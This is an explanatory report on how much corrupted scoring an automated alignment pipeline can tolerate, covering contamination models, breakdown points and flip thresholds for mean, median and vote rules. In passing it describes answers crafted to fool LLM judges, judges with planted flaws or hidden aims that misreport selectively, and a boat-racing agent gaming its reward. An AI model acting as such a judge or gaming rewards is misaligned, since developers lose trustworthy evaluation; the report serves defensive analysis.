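# How Much Corrupted Evaluation an Automated Alignment Pipeline Can Tolerate

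## Where scores enter an alignment pipeline and how they go wrong

Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. For a large language model, it follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. An alignment pipeline has the model produce answers, scores them, and trains the model towards the answers that scored well. A score may be a number out of ten, a pass or fail, or a preference between two answers. In an automated pipeline, most scores come from three kinds of software. Judges are language models prompted to grade other models' output, reward models predict human preferences, and verifiers return a pass or fail, as a test suite does for code.

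Training follows the scores, so whoever controls some of the scores has some control over the finished model. Statisticians have studied this problem since at least 1964, when Peter Huber asked how to estimate an average if a fixed fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary other source. For an alignment pipeline, we need to know what fraction of bad scores reverses a decision. That fraction depends heavily on how the pipeline combines its scores and what it does with the result.

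### From a sampled answer to a trained model

Two candidate behaviours, A and B, might be two answers to the same request for advice. Under honest and careful evaluation, A would average 7 on a scale of 0 to 10 and B would average 6. A is better by a margin (Δ) of one point, so a working pipeline should favour it.

The model in training, usually called the policy, samples two answers to the same prompt. Several judges score them, or users say which they prefer. The pipeline might keep the preferred answer and discard the other. More often it turns the comparison into a training signal, and where a bad score ends up depends on the method.

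The oldest of the current methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes its usual three phases. Developers first fine-tune the model on good demonstrations. They then collect preferences between pairs of sampled answers and fit a reward model to them, typically a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. In the third phase, they train the model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They penalize it for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Raters label a limited set of pairs, but the reward model scores everything the policy writes from then on, so an error in the labels can spread to prompts that no rater saw.

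Fitting a reward model requires some assumption about how preferences arise, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden reward r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from a picture of the rater. Each answer's reward reaches the rater with a random disturbance added, and the rater picks whichever total is larger. If the disturbances follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the formula above results. Only the difference in rewards matters. Rewards of 7 and 6 make A the winner in 73% of comparisons, and so would rewards of 107 and 106. (Fitted rewards have their own units, which need not match points on a ten-point scale. Treating them as equal here just keeps the arithmetic simple.)

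Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, does not use a separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Rearranging that solution expresses the reward through the policy's probabilities, and substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on the preference pairs. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model's ordering of the pair disagrees more strongly with the label. A false label on a pair that the model already orders correctly therefore causes a large correction in the wrong direction.

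For mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer, many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. It has no use for pairs. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, each gets a reward, and the advantage of an answer is

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation + a tiny constant).

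Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive, which *OR Else* (2026) explains as scoring above the group mean, and less likely if it scores below the mean. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than earlier methods, because an answer is valued only by comparison with the others in its group. One wrong verdict therefore changes the advantages of the whole group. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and the verifier passes only those two. Their advantages are +1.73 each, and the six wrong answers get −0.58. If the verifier also passes one wrong answer, that answer rises to +1.29, the two correct ones fall to +1.29, and the other five fall to −0.77.

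The pipeline uses scores again after training. Zeng and colleagues describe the usual final evaluation as a win rate, the share of prompts on which human raters or a judge model prefer the new model's answer to another model's. A pipeline may therefore use the same judges to train a model and to decide whether the training worked.

### Imprecision and contamination

Scores can be imprecise or contaminated, and the two problems need different remedies. Imprecise scores vary around the true value. A judge might give the same response a 5 on one reading and a 9 on another, but the errors average out over many readings. Contamination shifts scores in a particular direction, either because the scoring process is biased or because someone chose the score.

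Averaging scores across judges reduces random error. Suppose each judge's score for A or B misses the true average by about 2 points in either direction, with errors that are normally distributed and independent across judges. One judge scoring both answers will put B ahead of A about 36% of the time. Averaging the scores of 25 judges lowers that to about 4%, and averaging 100 lowers it to roughly 2 in 10,000. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), a study of judge panels from Amazon Web Services, states the general rule that with independent, unbiased judges, the expected squared error of the panel's mean is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of judges.

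If a tenth of A's scores are zeros regardless of A's quality, the expected mean falls to 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.3, which removes 0.7 of the panel's one-point margin. In Acharya and colleagues' notation, this shift is the contamination rate multiplied by the distance between the average corrupted score and the true mean, so it does not depend on the number of judges. Adding judges only makes the estimate of the wrong mean more precise. They also prove that if scores are unbounded, any contamination rate above zero lets an adversary move the mean as far as it likes. A ten-point scale limits the damage, provided the software rejects scores outside the scale.

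Preferences blur this distinction, because a preference label records which response the rater preferred but not by how much. If response A's reward is higher than B's by one, an honest rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model will still prefer B in 27% of comparisons. Each of those labels contradicts the true order, even though nothing has malfunctioned. A majority vote of 25 such raters would get the pair wrong less than 1% of the time. A dataset in which a quarter of the labels contradict the true order could therefore be entirely free of contamination, or it could contain a block of labels that somebody flipped on purpose.

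### Routes to contamination

Some contamination occurs without an adversary. A judge replies in text, and a small program called a parser extracts the numbers. Acharya and colleagues describe a common design in which the parser returns a row of zeros whenever the reply is malformed, lacks a field, or is a refusal. A reply that awards a 7 but contains a stray bracket is then recorded as a definite 0. This is avoidable. In *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data with language models, replies with no valid score resulted in missing labels instead. Missing scores make an average less precise, but they do not lower it unless the failures fall mainly on one kind of answer.

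The answer being evaluated can also corrupt the score, because the judge has to read it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that judges have approved answers consisting only of a colon. It cites measurements by Zhao and colleagues, who submitted single symbols and stock opening phrases as answers to several judges. Llama-3-70B wrongly approved them 80.6% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. All four models are now old, and the spread suggests that the weakness varies widely between judges. According to the survey, size alone does not protect a judge.

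Human raters can themselves be attackers. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne point out in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) that developers crowdsource preferences, including from users of products such as ChatGPT. Someone with many accounts can submit many ratings, and a hostile rating looks exactly like a sincere one from a person with unusual taste.

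Corruption can also originate upstream of the judges. Researchers have documented that individual judges favour answers because of their position, their length, or because the same model wrote them. Judges built on one base model may all inherit the same bias or planted flaw, in which case a panel of five would tend to make the same errors. The hardest case to rule out is a judge that acquired its own aims in training without its developers' knowledge. It could grade routine comparisons accurately and misreport only the few that bear on those aims, which would barely change its measured accuracy. Models' documented preference for their own writing is much milder and can be explained without a hidden aim. A formal model of the adversary should specify how much a corrupted source knows and whether it can coordinate with others.

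### How often scoring fails without an adversary

Acharya and colleagues measured how often ordinary parser failures occur, which gives a baseline for the percentages later in this report. Across 13 openly available judge models scoring two sets of answers with human reference scores, the average failure rate was 0.59% on HelpSteer 2 and 3.38% on HelpSteer 3. A panel's average can come mostly from one bad judge. The smallest judge, Gemma-4B, failed on 33% of the multilingual HelpSteer 3 samples. If that rate holds for all its HelpSteer 3 scores, it accounts for about three quarters of the failures there, and the other twelve judges average below 1%.

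Preference data look far worse, though much of the disagreement is probably honest. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports that 20–40% of the preference pairs in common use are noisy, meaning that they contradict a ground truth such as an expert's choice. Its figure for human crowd workers, 19–37%, comes from the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues that established the use of language models as judges. The error rates it collects for reward models range from about 21% on summaries of Reddit posts to about 37% on Meta's helpfulness and safety data. Human annotators in the TaP study agreed with one another close to 80% of the time, above the 60–75% the study gives as a reference point, but this still means that two conscientious people differed on roughly one pair in five.

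Fujisawa and colleagues write that preference datasets may contain over 20% noisy labels, and they estimate about 25% for Anthropic's widely used helpful-and-harmless dataset. They made this estimate without any trusted labels, by training a model with a loss that discounts improbable preferences and then measuring how much of the data the model had in effect set aside. The method deserves some caution because, in a controlled test on film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, it estimated only 24% at the default setting, although it was close to perfect on dialogue data. When the researchers read the pairs the model had set aside, they found many prompts that a model should refuse, each with two answers that supplied the information. A rater has no right choice between two unacceptable answers, so the fault in these cases lies more with the question than with the label.

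A verifier can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the example of a false negative in which a rule marks 12/36 wrong because the answer key has 1/3. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, their language-model verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey, while a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) also found that rule-based checkers erred mainly by rejecting correct answers. Across several mathematical datasets, the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and more as the model writing the answers grew stronger.

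When correct answers are scarce, a false-positive rate of one third can mean that most approved answers are wrong. If a policy solves a quarter of its problems, that language-model verifier will pass about 21 correct answers and 25 wrong ones in every hundred attempts. The effect on training depends on whether the policy can learn to produce the wrong answers that pass.

All of these rates can change with the outputs being judged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested safety judges against human labels on the distorted outputs that attacks on a model tend to produce. The judges' accuracy often fell close to chance, although earlier validation had reported high agreement with people.

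## Deciding what the adversary can corrupt, and in what unit

A claim that a pipeline withstands 5% bad scores is incomplete without an account of how the bad scores arise and what the 5% is a percentage of. Random errors in 5% of scores do far less harm than errors an adversary places in 5% of scores after reading all the others. Corrupting 5% of ratings is also a different threat from corrupting 5% of judges, accounts or prompts. Statisticians call the corrupted share the contamination rate, ε, and have a few standard models of how an adversary may use it.

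### From random flips to coordinated attackers

In the mildest model, each preference label flips with probability p, regardless of what the answers contain. If honest raters prefer answer A in a share s of comparisons, the recorded share is p + (1 − 2p)s. With s at 73% and p at 20%, A still wins 64% of the recorded comparisons, and for any p below one half, enough labels will put A ahead. Careless clicking roughly fits this model, and noise added deliberately for privacy fits it exactly. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) studies systems that flip labels at a rate they control so that no stored label reveals a rater's real opinion.

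In Huber's model, scores are corrupted at random, and the adversary chooses the distribution of the bad values. Scores come from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the distribution of honest scores and Q can be any distribution, which the adversary must fix without seeing the honest scores. Acharya and colleagues use this model for judges that fail in a consistent direction, such as one that rates everything near the maximum. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, a 2023 paper on detecting a shifted average, describes a slightly stronger, "oblivious" adversary. This adversary can coordinate its false scores but must commit to them in advance, much like a ring of accounts voting from a script.

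*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines the strong contamination model, in which the adversary inspects n honest samples, removes up to εn of them and puts anything it likes in their place. It can therefore erase the honest scores that matter most, whereas Huber's adversary can only add samples, as *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) points out. Strong contamination is the right model for someone with write access to a finished dataset, such as a compromised labelling contractor.

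A strong adversary can overturn a majority with fewer bad votes than it would take under Huber's model. Suppose A beats B by 55 to 45 among 100 honest raters. A strong adversary can switch six of A's votes, and B wins 51 to 49. Under Huber's model, bad votes for B replace votes at random, including some that B already had. A's expected share falls to 55% × (1 − ε), which stays above half until ε reaches about 9%.

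Computer scientists call a source Byzantine if it can send anything, including false reports coordinated with other sources. This model limits how many sources are corrupted but not how much each can falsify. Examples include a judge with a planted flaw, a judge with hidden aims, and a hijacked machine in a training cluster.

Online learning, where the system updates itself while labels are still coming in, often calls for a fixed budget of corruptions instead of a rate. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, allow an adversary to see each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, up to C flips in K rounds. They prove that their algorithm's total loss grows at most like √K + C, leaving aside factors for the size of the problem and the degree of risk aversion. The average loss per round is therefore at most about 1/√K + C/K.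 Over a long run, the effect of a fixed number of flips on this average shrinks toward zero, while the effect of a steady percentage does not. The budget model suits an attacker who has a finite stock of accounts or who will lose access once discovered. The algorithm needs an upper limit on C at the start.

### The unit being counted

If 100 candidate answers have 100 ratings each, an adversary who can corrupt 1% of the 10,000 ratings can corrupt every rating of one candidate. No rule for combining scores can then recover that candidate's quality, because no honest rating of it remains. If the 1% limit applies to each candidate separately, the adversary can corrupt only one rating per candidate and can change only very close results.

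| Unit | An example of 1% | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 100 of 10,000, placed freely | All ratings of one candidate |
| Judges | 1 of 100, each rating every candidate | 1% of each candidate's ratings |
| User accounts | 10 of 1,000, each rating ten times as often as an honest user | 9% of all ratings, and more where the accounts concentrate |
| Prompts | 100 of 10,000 | Possibly every label on one narrow topic |
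| Gradient workers | 1 of 100 machines, each computing a share of every training update | 1% of the inputs to each update |

Capping the number of ratings per account would bring the 9% back down to 1%. With judges, a corruption rate as low as 1% is usually impossible. Acharya and colleagues put typical panels at 3 to 13 judges, so a single corrupted judge is 8% to 33% of the panel. If several judges run on one base model, it is safer to count base models than judges.

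Converting a corruption rate from one unit to another can change it enormously. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023) gives the formula for a table in which each cell goes bad independently with probability ε. A row of d cells contains at least one bad cell with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^d. With 15 columns and 5% bad cells, more than half the rows are affected, so methods that tolerate only a minority of bad rows lose their guarantee. In GRPO, where the policy learns from groups of answers, if 1% of verdicts were bad at random, about 8% of groups of eight would contain at least one. If each gradient worker handles 256 training examples and 1% of examples are bad at random, about 92% of workers hold at least one. Most of those workers' gradients will be only slightly off, but a guarantee based on the number of corrupted workers no longer applies. *Cellwise Outliers* (2026) notes that scattered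 errors and wholly corrupted rows can also occur together, as they would on a panel with parser failures and one hijacked judge.

Pairwise comparison also multiplies the corruption rate. If 5 of 100 answers contain text that fools the judge, and it compares every pair, nearly 10% of the comparisons involve at least one of those five. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes the same pattern in network data, where one corrupted node can corrupt an entire row and column of the table.

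Counting by source can also help the defender. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) considers sources that each supply k items, where an adversary controls a fraction ε of the sources. When the honest sources all draw from the same distribution, the unavoidable error is proportional to ε/√k, so it is ten times smaller with a hundred items per source than with one. This is because an honest batch differs from the true distribution by about 1/√k by chance, and a corrupted batch that differs by much more stands out. But if honest sources may differ from the target by η, an error of about 2η can remain however much data arrives, and users with different tastes may differ a great deal. The proof for the paper's main algorithm covers only ε below 1/900.

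### Why one half is the limit

Suppose five of ten judges give an answer a 6 and the other five give it a 9. An adversary might control either group, so the correct score could be 6 or 9. Any rule for combining the scores must return the same number in both cases, so in one of them it will be wrong by at least 1.5 points. An adversary that controls more than half the judges can always create this ambiguity by having them score as an honest majority would if the truth were different, which makes the honest judges look like the corrupted minority.

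Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, prove a general version. The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest fraction of scores an adversary must corrupt to move the result arbitrarily far. They show that it cannot exceed one half for any translation-equivariant rule, meaning one whose result rises by c whenever every score rises by c. Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, gives a short version of the proof. Given 2k scores, an adversary can raise k of them by c to make one dataset, or lower the other k by c to make another. Every score in the first dataset is c higher than in the second, so their results must also differ by c. As c grows, the two results cannot both stay near the original one, even though each dataset has only half its scores corrupted.

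The proof's premises include equivariance, which excludes some sensible rules as well as useless ones. A rule that always returns 5, for example, never breaks down but is useless, as Oja notes. Davies and Gather observe that prior knowledge of the possible range can raise the breakdown point to 1. A scale from 0 to 10 provides that knowledge, but it does little to protect a pipeline, because an adversary who wants B to beat A needs to move the result by only about a point, and the scale leaves room for that.

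The argument also assumes that the corrupted scores imitate honest ones perfectly. Davies and Gather give an example with three numbers near 1.5 and three more far away. Every equivariant rule breaks down if the distant three are an exact shifted copy of the others, but it is easy to construct a rule that survives if one of them is off by 0.01. They admit that such a rule may seem artificial, but they also mention a plausible case in which an analyst can find a few points lying very close to a straight line even though 99% of the data is noise. The limit of one half therefore applies to adversaries who know what honest scores look like, which anyone who can download the same judge models can find out.

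A corrupted minority still leaves some error, for much the same reason. Suppose 54% of a verifier's verdicts are passes, and 10% of the verdicts are bad under Huber's model. The honest pass rate could be 60%, if all the bad verdicts were fails, or 49%, if they were all passes. Collecting more verdicts will never narrow that range. Diakonikolas and Kane use the same construction, in which two different true distributions produce the same mixture, to prove that an error proportional to the contamination rate ε remains for normally distributed data even with unlimited samples. When only the variance is known to be bounded, the error can be proportional to √ε. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) finds that knowing the range of the rewards reduces the error of its robust average from order √ε to order ε. At a contamination rate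 of 1%, that reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.01, before constants. Rejecting scores outside the scale takes little effort and is worth doing for this reason alone.

### Trusted labels and known structure

A few evaluations that the adversary can't corrupt can break the tie. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that even when most data is corrupt, an algorithm can often produce a short list of answers with at least one close to the truth. Trusted data can then be used to choose from the list, and the amount required grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. In the ten-judge example, the list is 6 and 9, and one reliable evaluation would be enough to choose between them. The final answer can't be better than the best item on the list, and *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy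 lists.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) applies this idea to crowdsourced ratings when only a fraction α of raters is reliable. Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, so they form a large cluster. At most 1/α separate clusters of that size can exist, or five if 20% of raters are reliable. The manager of the rating task rates a few random items and keeps the cluster that agrees best with those ratings. Without the manager's ratings, the task is impossible for α below one half, because dishonest raters could copy the reliable raters' pattern of ratings with the items shuffled.

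The manager's workload does not grow with the number of raters, but the bound on each rater's workload scales with 1/α³, where α is the fraction of raters who are reliable. Going from 50% reliable raters to 20% multiplies that bound by about 16. The proof also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and that the manager submits ratings after everyone else, so that nobody can adapt to them.

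Known structure in the corruption can work as well as trusted labels. If every label flips with a known probability of 80%, the pipeline can reverse them all and face a 20% flip rate. Only a rate of exactly 50% destroys the information. An adversary does more damage by corrupting labels after the random flips than before them. To undo a known flip rate of 25%, the pipeline subtracts 0.25 from the recorded share and divides by 0.5, which doubles the influence of every label. This restores the influence that the flips removed from labels corrupted earlier, but it doubles the adversary's influence through labels corrupted afterwards. Zhou and colleagues prove error bounds for both orders and conclude that corruption is harder to handle when it comes after the flips, which are the privacy step in their setting.

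### Corrupted reward channels

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between situations, called states, and collects rewards. Because the agent chooses which states to visit, it can end up seeking out those with corrupted rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives each state a true reward between 0 and 1 and a corruption function that turns it into the reward the agent observes. In the paper's leading example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race.

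They first prove that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret (its shortfall against an agent that knows the truth) is at least half the largest possible. Every world then has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards. Over t steps, the agent's true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other.

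Learning requires some limit on the corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that designers can guarantee certain states to be safe, perhaps those inside the laboratory, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. These assumptions are not enough for an ordinary agent. In an environment with 100 risky states, two of them corrupt, the agent can lose 0.99 of a possible reward of 1 at every step in the long run. One corrupt state appears to give a high reward but gives almost none, and the other gives the best reward but doesn't appear to. Even an agent that reasons correctly about possible corruption can fail this way, because it learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, and no other state provides evidence against what it observes there.

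A quantilising agent limits the damage by picking at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward. If high-reward states are plentiful, Everitt and colleagues bound its average regret by 1 − (1 − √(q/N))², where q is the number of corrupt states and N is the total number of states. The bound is about 0.26 per step for two corrupt states in 100, and about 0.06 for one in 1,000.

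Letting the agent learn about a state's reward while in other states can remove the problem altogether. For instance, it could ask a person in the kitchen how valuable it is to stand in the shower. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from one safe state or from more than 2q states. With more than 2q observations, at most q are wrong, so a majority vote gives the right answer. The limit is again one half, here counted in observing states.

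A smaller example in the paper has two states, at most one of them corrupt. If the agent observes in both states that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1, it can trust these values, since any others would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary agent, which learns each state's reward only from that state, could rule out only one of the four possible pairs of values.

The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it observes, not on what it observes. For a panel of judges, faults must therefore come from the individual judges rather than from the answer they are judging. An answer containing text that fools every judge violates this assumption, and adding more judges of the same kind would only increase the majority for the wrong verdict. A trusted evaluation made without exposure to the misleading text would still help.

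## Finding the fraction of bad scores that reverses one comparison

In the running example, honest judges give answer A an average of 7 out of 10 and answer B an average of 6, and an adversary wants B to win. The number of scores the adversary must corrupt depends on the rule that combines them. The flip threshold (ε*) is the smallest contamination rate at which B ties A, and above it B wins. Statisticians usually compare such rules by their breakdown points, but a breakdown point can be far higher than the fraction of bad scores that reverses a close comparison.

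### The breakdown point

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in a 1968 doctoral thesis and published the definition in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971). Hampel was treating the effect of bad data as linear, so that twice as many bad observations cause twice the shift, and wanted to know how much bad data would make this approximation unreliable. Hampel (2005) credits J. L. Hodges's "tolerance of extreme values" from 1967 as the inspiration. The original definition was for infinitely large samples, but in 1983 David Donoho and Peter Huber popularised a version for finite samples, which suits a panel of judges better.

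In that version, as Davies and Gather state it, the breakdown point of a rule that combines n scores is

(1/n) × the smallest number of bad scores that can move the result arbitrarily far.

A single bad score can move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean of n scores has a breakdown point of 1/n. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest scores and the same share of the lowest, then averages the rest. If it drops 10% at each end of 20 scores, it removes two huge scores but not three, so its breakdown point is 3/20. With the same 10% trimming, the breakdown point approaches 10% as the number of scores grows. The median has a breakdown point of about one half, which is the upper limit.

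Some authors count the largest number of bad scores a rule withstands instead of the smallest number that breaks it. The MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) do this, so they give 0 for the mean and 2/5 instead of 3/5 for the median of five scores. The difference is trivial for a thousand scores but not for a small panel. Acharya and colleagues count the smallest number that breaks the rule and get 2/3 for three judges, although they point out that such a panel withstands only one bad judge.

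On a scale from 0 to 10, any rule that returns a number on the scale formally has a breakdown point of 100%, which the MIT notes call trivial. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) uses a version that still works on a bounded scale, in which a rule breaks down when bad data push its result to the edge of its range. Bad scores can pull the median to 0 if they make up just over half of all scores. The mean reaches 0 only if every score is 0, so its breakdown point is 100%, and by this measure it looks twice as robust as the median. Yet in the running example, bad scores from a tenth of the judges can give the wrong answer the higher mean.

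Xuming He (2005), in another comment on Davies and Gather's paper, recommends following the spirit of the definition of breakdown over its letter, since anyone can make a rule formally unbreakable by capping its output at some large number. In spirit, a result has broken down when it becomes "totally uninformative or unusable". A comparison that puts two answers in the wrong order surely meets that description. Ylvisaker (1977) had already measured robustness at the level of a decision in *Test Resistance*, which defined a statistical test's resistance to acceptance and to rejection and proposed reporting both alongside the significance level.

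Davies and Gather defend the infinity in the usual definition because it keeps the definition simple, which is a reasonable defense. A flip threshold depends on the margin between the answers, and often on the scale and on how much honest judges disagree, so a pipeline has a separate threshold for every comparison it makes.

### The flip threshold of the mean

Suppose the adversary controls a random fraction ε of the judges, and each of them gives A a zero and B the top score, S. If μ_A and μ_B are the honest averages, the panel's averages become

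A: (1 − ε)μ_A  
B: (1 − ε)μ_B + εS.

A stays ahead while (1 − ε)Δ is greater than εS, where Δ is the margin μ_A − μ_B. The two averages meet at

ε* = Δ/(S + Δ).

With a margin of one point on a ten-point scale, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%, and both answers then average 6.36. The threshold depends only on the margin and the scale, so it is the same for answers worth 4 and 3. A margin of half a point lowers it to 4.8%. As S grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero, which matches the mean's breakdown point of zero on an unbounded scale.

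If an adversary can only lower A's scores, A's average becomes (1 − ε) × 7, which falls to B's 6 when 1/7 of A's scores, or 14.3%, are corrupted. If it can only raise B's scores, B's average becomes 6 + 4ε, which reaches A's 7 when 25% of B's scores are corrupted. Lowering A's scores takes fewer corruptions because each one removes seven points on average, while each corrupted score for B adds only four.

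The number of bad scores needed to reverse the comparison therefore depends on whether the adversary controls whole judges or individual ratings. If 100 judges each score both answers, the adversary needs to control ten judges, who submit 20 of the 200 ratings. If it can corrupt individual ratings instead, it needs only 15 (7.5%), all of them zeros given to A.

Corruption that affects both answers in the same way does not reverse their order. If a faulty parser turns 20% of each answer's scores into zeros, the averages fall to 5.6 and 4.8, and A still leads. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018) make the same observation about medians, though contamination can produce a tie, in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, a study of how to find the best of several options from partly corrupted measurements. Parser failures can reverse the order when one answer triggers more of them,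 for example because its formatting confuses the judges.

In practice, a pipeline's operators can see only the observed margin, not the true one. Horowitz and Manski recommend starting from the observed data and working out which true values could have produced them. If A leads by D in the observed averages, hostile judges can account for at most εS of that lead, so the honest judges must favour A on average whenever ε is below D/S. With S = 10, an observed lead of one point guarantees this as long as ε is below 10%. One suspect judge on a panel of five makes ε 20%, so A would have to lead by more than two points before anyone could be sure that the other four judges prefer it on average.

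### The flip threshold of the median

The median limits the damage from any one score, but people often overstate its protection. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses five language models to score the harm in medical advice, states that two adversarial judges cannot corrupt its median, because the result equals the median of the three reliable scores. That holds if one hostile score is too high and the other too low. If both are too low, the median is the lowest of the three honest scores. Suppose the honest judges give A scores of 6, 7 and 8, and give B scores of 5, 6 and 7. Two hostile judges then give A zeros and B tens. A's median falls from 7 to 6 and B's rises from 6 to 7, so B wins with 40% of the panel corrupted.

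With many judges, Altschuler and colleagues' exact formula for the shift in a contaminated median gives the flip threshold. Suppose again that a random fraction ε of the judges is hostile and gives A low scores. Half of all A's scores must lie above the new median, and all of those are honest. Honest scores make up 1 − ε of the total, so the share of honest scores above the new median is

1/(2(1 − ε)).

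At a contamination rate of 10%, A's median falls to a level that 55.6% of A's honest scores exceed. B's median rises in the same way. If the honest scores for both answers are roughly normal with the same standard deviation σ, the medians meet halfway between the answers, at 6.5. The share of A's honest scores above that point is Φ(Δ/2σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Setting the two shares equal gives

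ε* = 1 − 1/(2Φ(Δ/2σ)).

If honest scores typically differ from their average by one point (σ = 1), the threshold is 27.7%. At σ = 2 it is 16.5%, so corrupting a sixth of the judges can reverse this comparison even though the median has a 50% breakdown point. The adversary only has to move each median by half a point. The comparison withstands nearly 50% corruption only when the margin is large compared with the disagreement among honest judges.

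Hampel's straight line gives the quick estimate ε* ≈ 0.4Δ/σ. His rule of thumb is that such lines are very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. For σ = 2 the estimate is 20%, which is slightly too high.

The size of the bad scores matters a lot for the mean but hardly at all for the median. At the threshold, a hostile judge that gives A a 6 and B a 7 has the same effect on the median as one that gives them 0 and 10, and its scores look ordinary. With the mean, hostile judges that give only those moderate scores would have to make up half the panel to reverse the comparison. Filtering out extreme scores can therefore protect the mean a great deal while doing almost nothing for the median.

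The median's advantage over the mean disappears as honest judges disagree more. At σ = 4, the median's threshold is 9.0% and the mean's is 9.1%. The normal approximation is less reliable at that spread, because it would put more than a quarter of A's scores outside the scale. Scores between 0 and 10 that average 7 can have a standard deviation of at most 4.6, which occurs when 70% are tens and 30% are zeros. If A's scores follow that split and B's are 60% tens and 40% zeros, both medians are 10 even when every judge is honest, while the mean still ranks A first. When honest scores vary widely on a bounded scale, switching from the mean to the median may therefore not improve tolerance to bad scores, and it can leave the two answers tied.

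More elaborate rules, such as median-of-means or the geometric median, cannot exceed the median's threshold in the normal case. Acharya and colleagues derive the condition under which two different true scores become indistinguishable under Huber's model. Solving it for ε gives the formula above. At that rate, the adversary can give A and B the same distribution of recorded scores, so no rule that processes the two sets separately can determine which answer is better.

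### Verdicts and preferences

With pass/fail verdicts, the median is a majority vote. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal consultation, uses the median of three judges for this reason. If two judges award a 1 and the third a 0, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, a value that no judge gave. *DLawBench* compares the two methods across 168,383 three-judge scores. In the two categories that rely most on professional judgment, using the mean would have changed more than half the scores by over 0.05.

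If a share s of honest judges passes an answer, with s above one half, a random fraction ε of hostile judges brings the pass share down to (1 − ε)s. The majority is lost at

ε* = 1 − 1/(2s).

An answer that 70% of honest judges would pass still passes until 28.6% of the panel is hostile, and one that 90% would pass still passes until 44.4% is. These thresholds come from the median's formula, with s, the share of honest judges who would pass the answer, in place of Φ(Δ/2σ). The same formula applies because a comparison of medians depends only on how many scores fall on each side of the midpoint.

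If a random 10% of the verdicts are bad, as in the earlier example, most of the honest verdicts could still be fails when the observed pass share is 54%. Under Horowitz and Manski's bounds, the observed share must exceed 55% to guarantee that most honest verdicts are passes, or 60% if an adversary could choose which verdicts to replace.

When every judge scores both answers, a pipeline can also take a majority vote on which answer each judge scored higher. With σ = 2 and independent errors, an honest judge scores A higher 64% of the time, and the vote favors A until 21.7% of the judges are hostile. With the same judges, comparing median scores fails at 16.5% and comparing means fails at 9.1%. Comparing each judge's two scores keeps information that separate medians discard. This helps more when some judges are lenient and others strict, because a judge's leniency raises both scores and cancels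 out. Acharya and colleagues' condition, applied to pairs of scores, shows that no rule could tolerate more than 21.7% here if the errors are normal. The vote can't be used when different raters score A and B, as often happens with user ratings.

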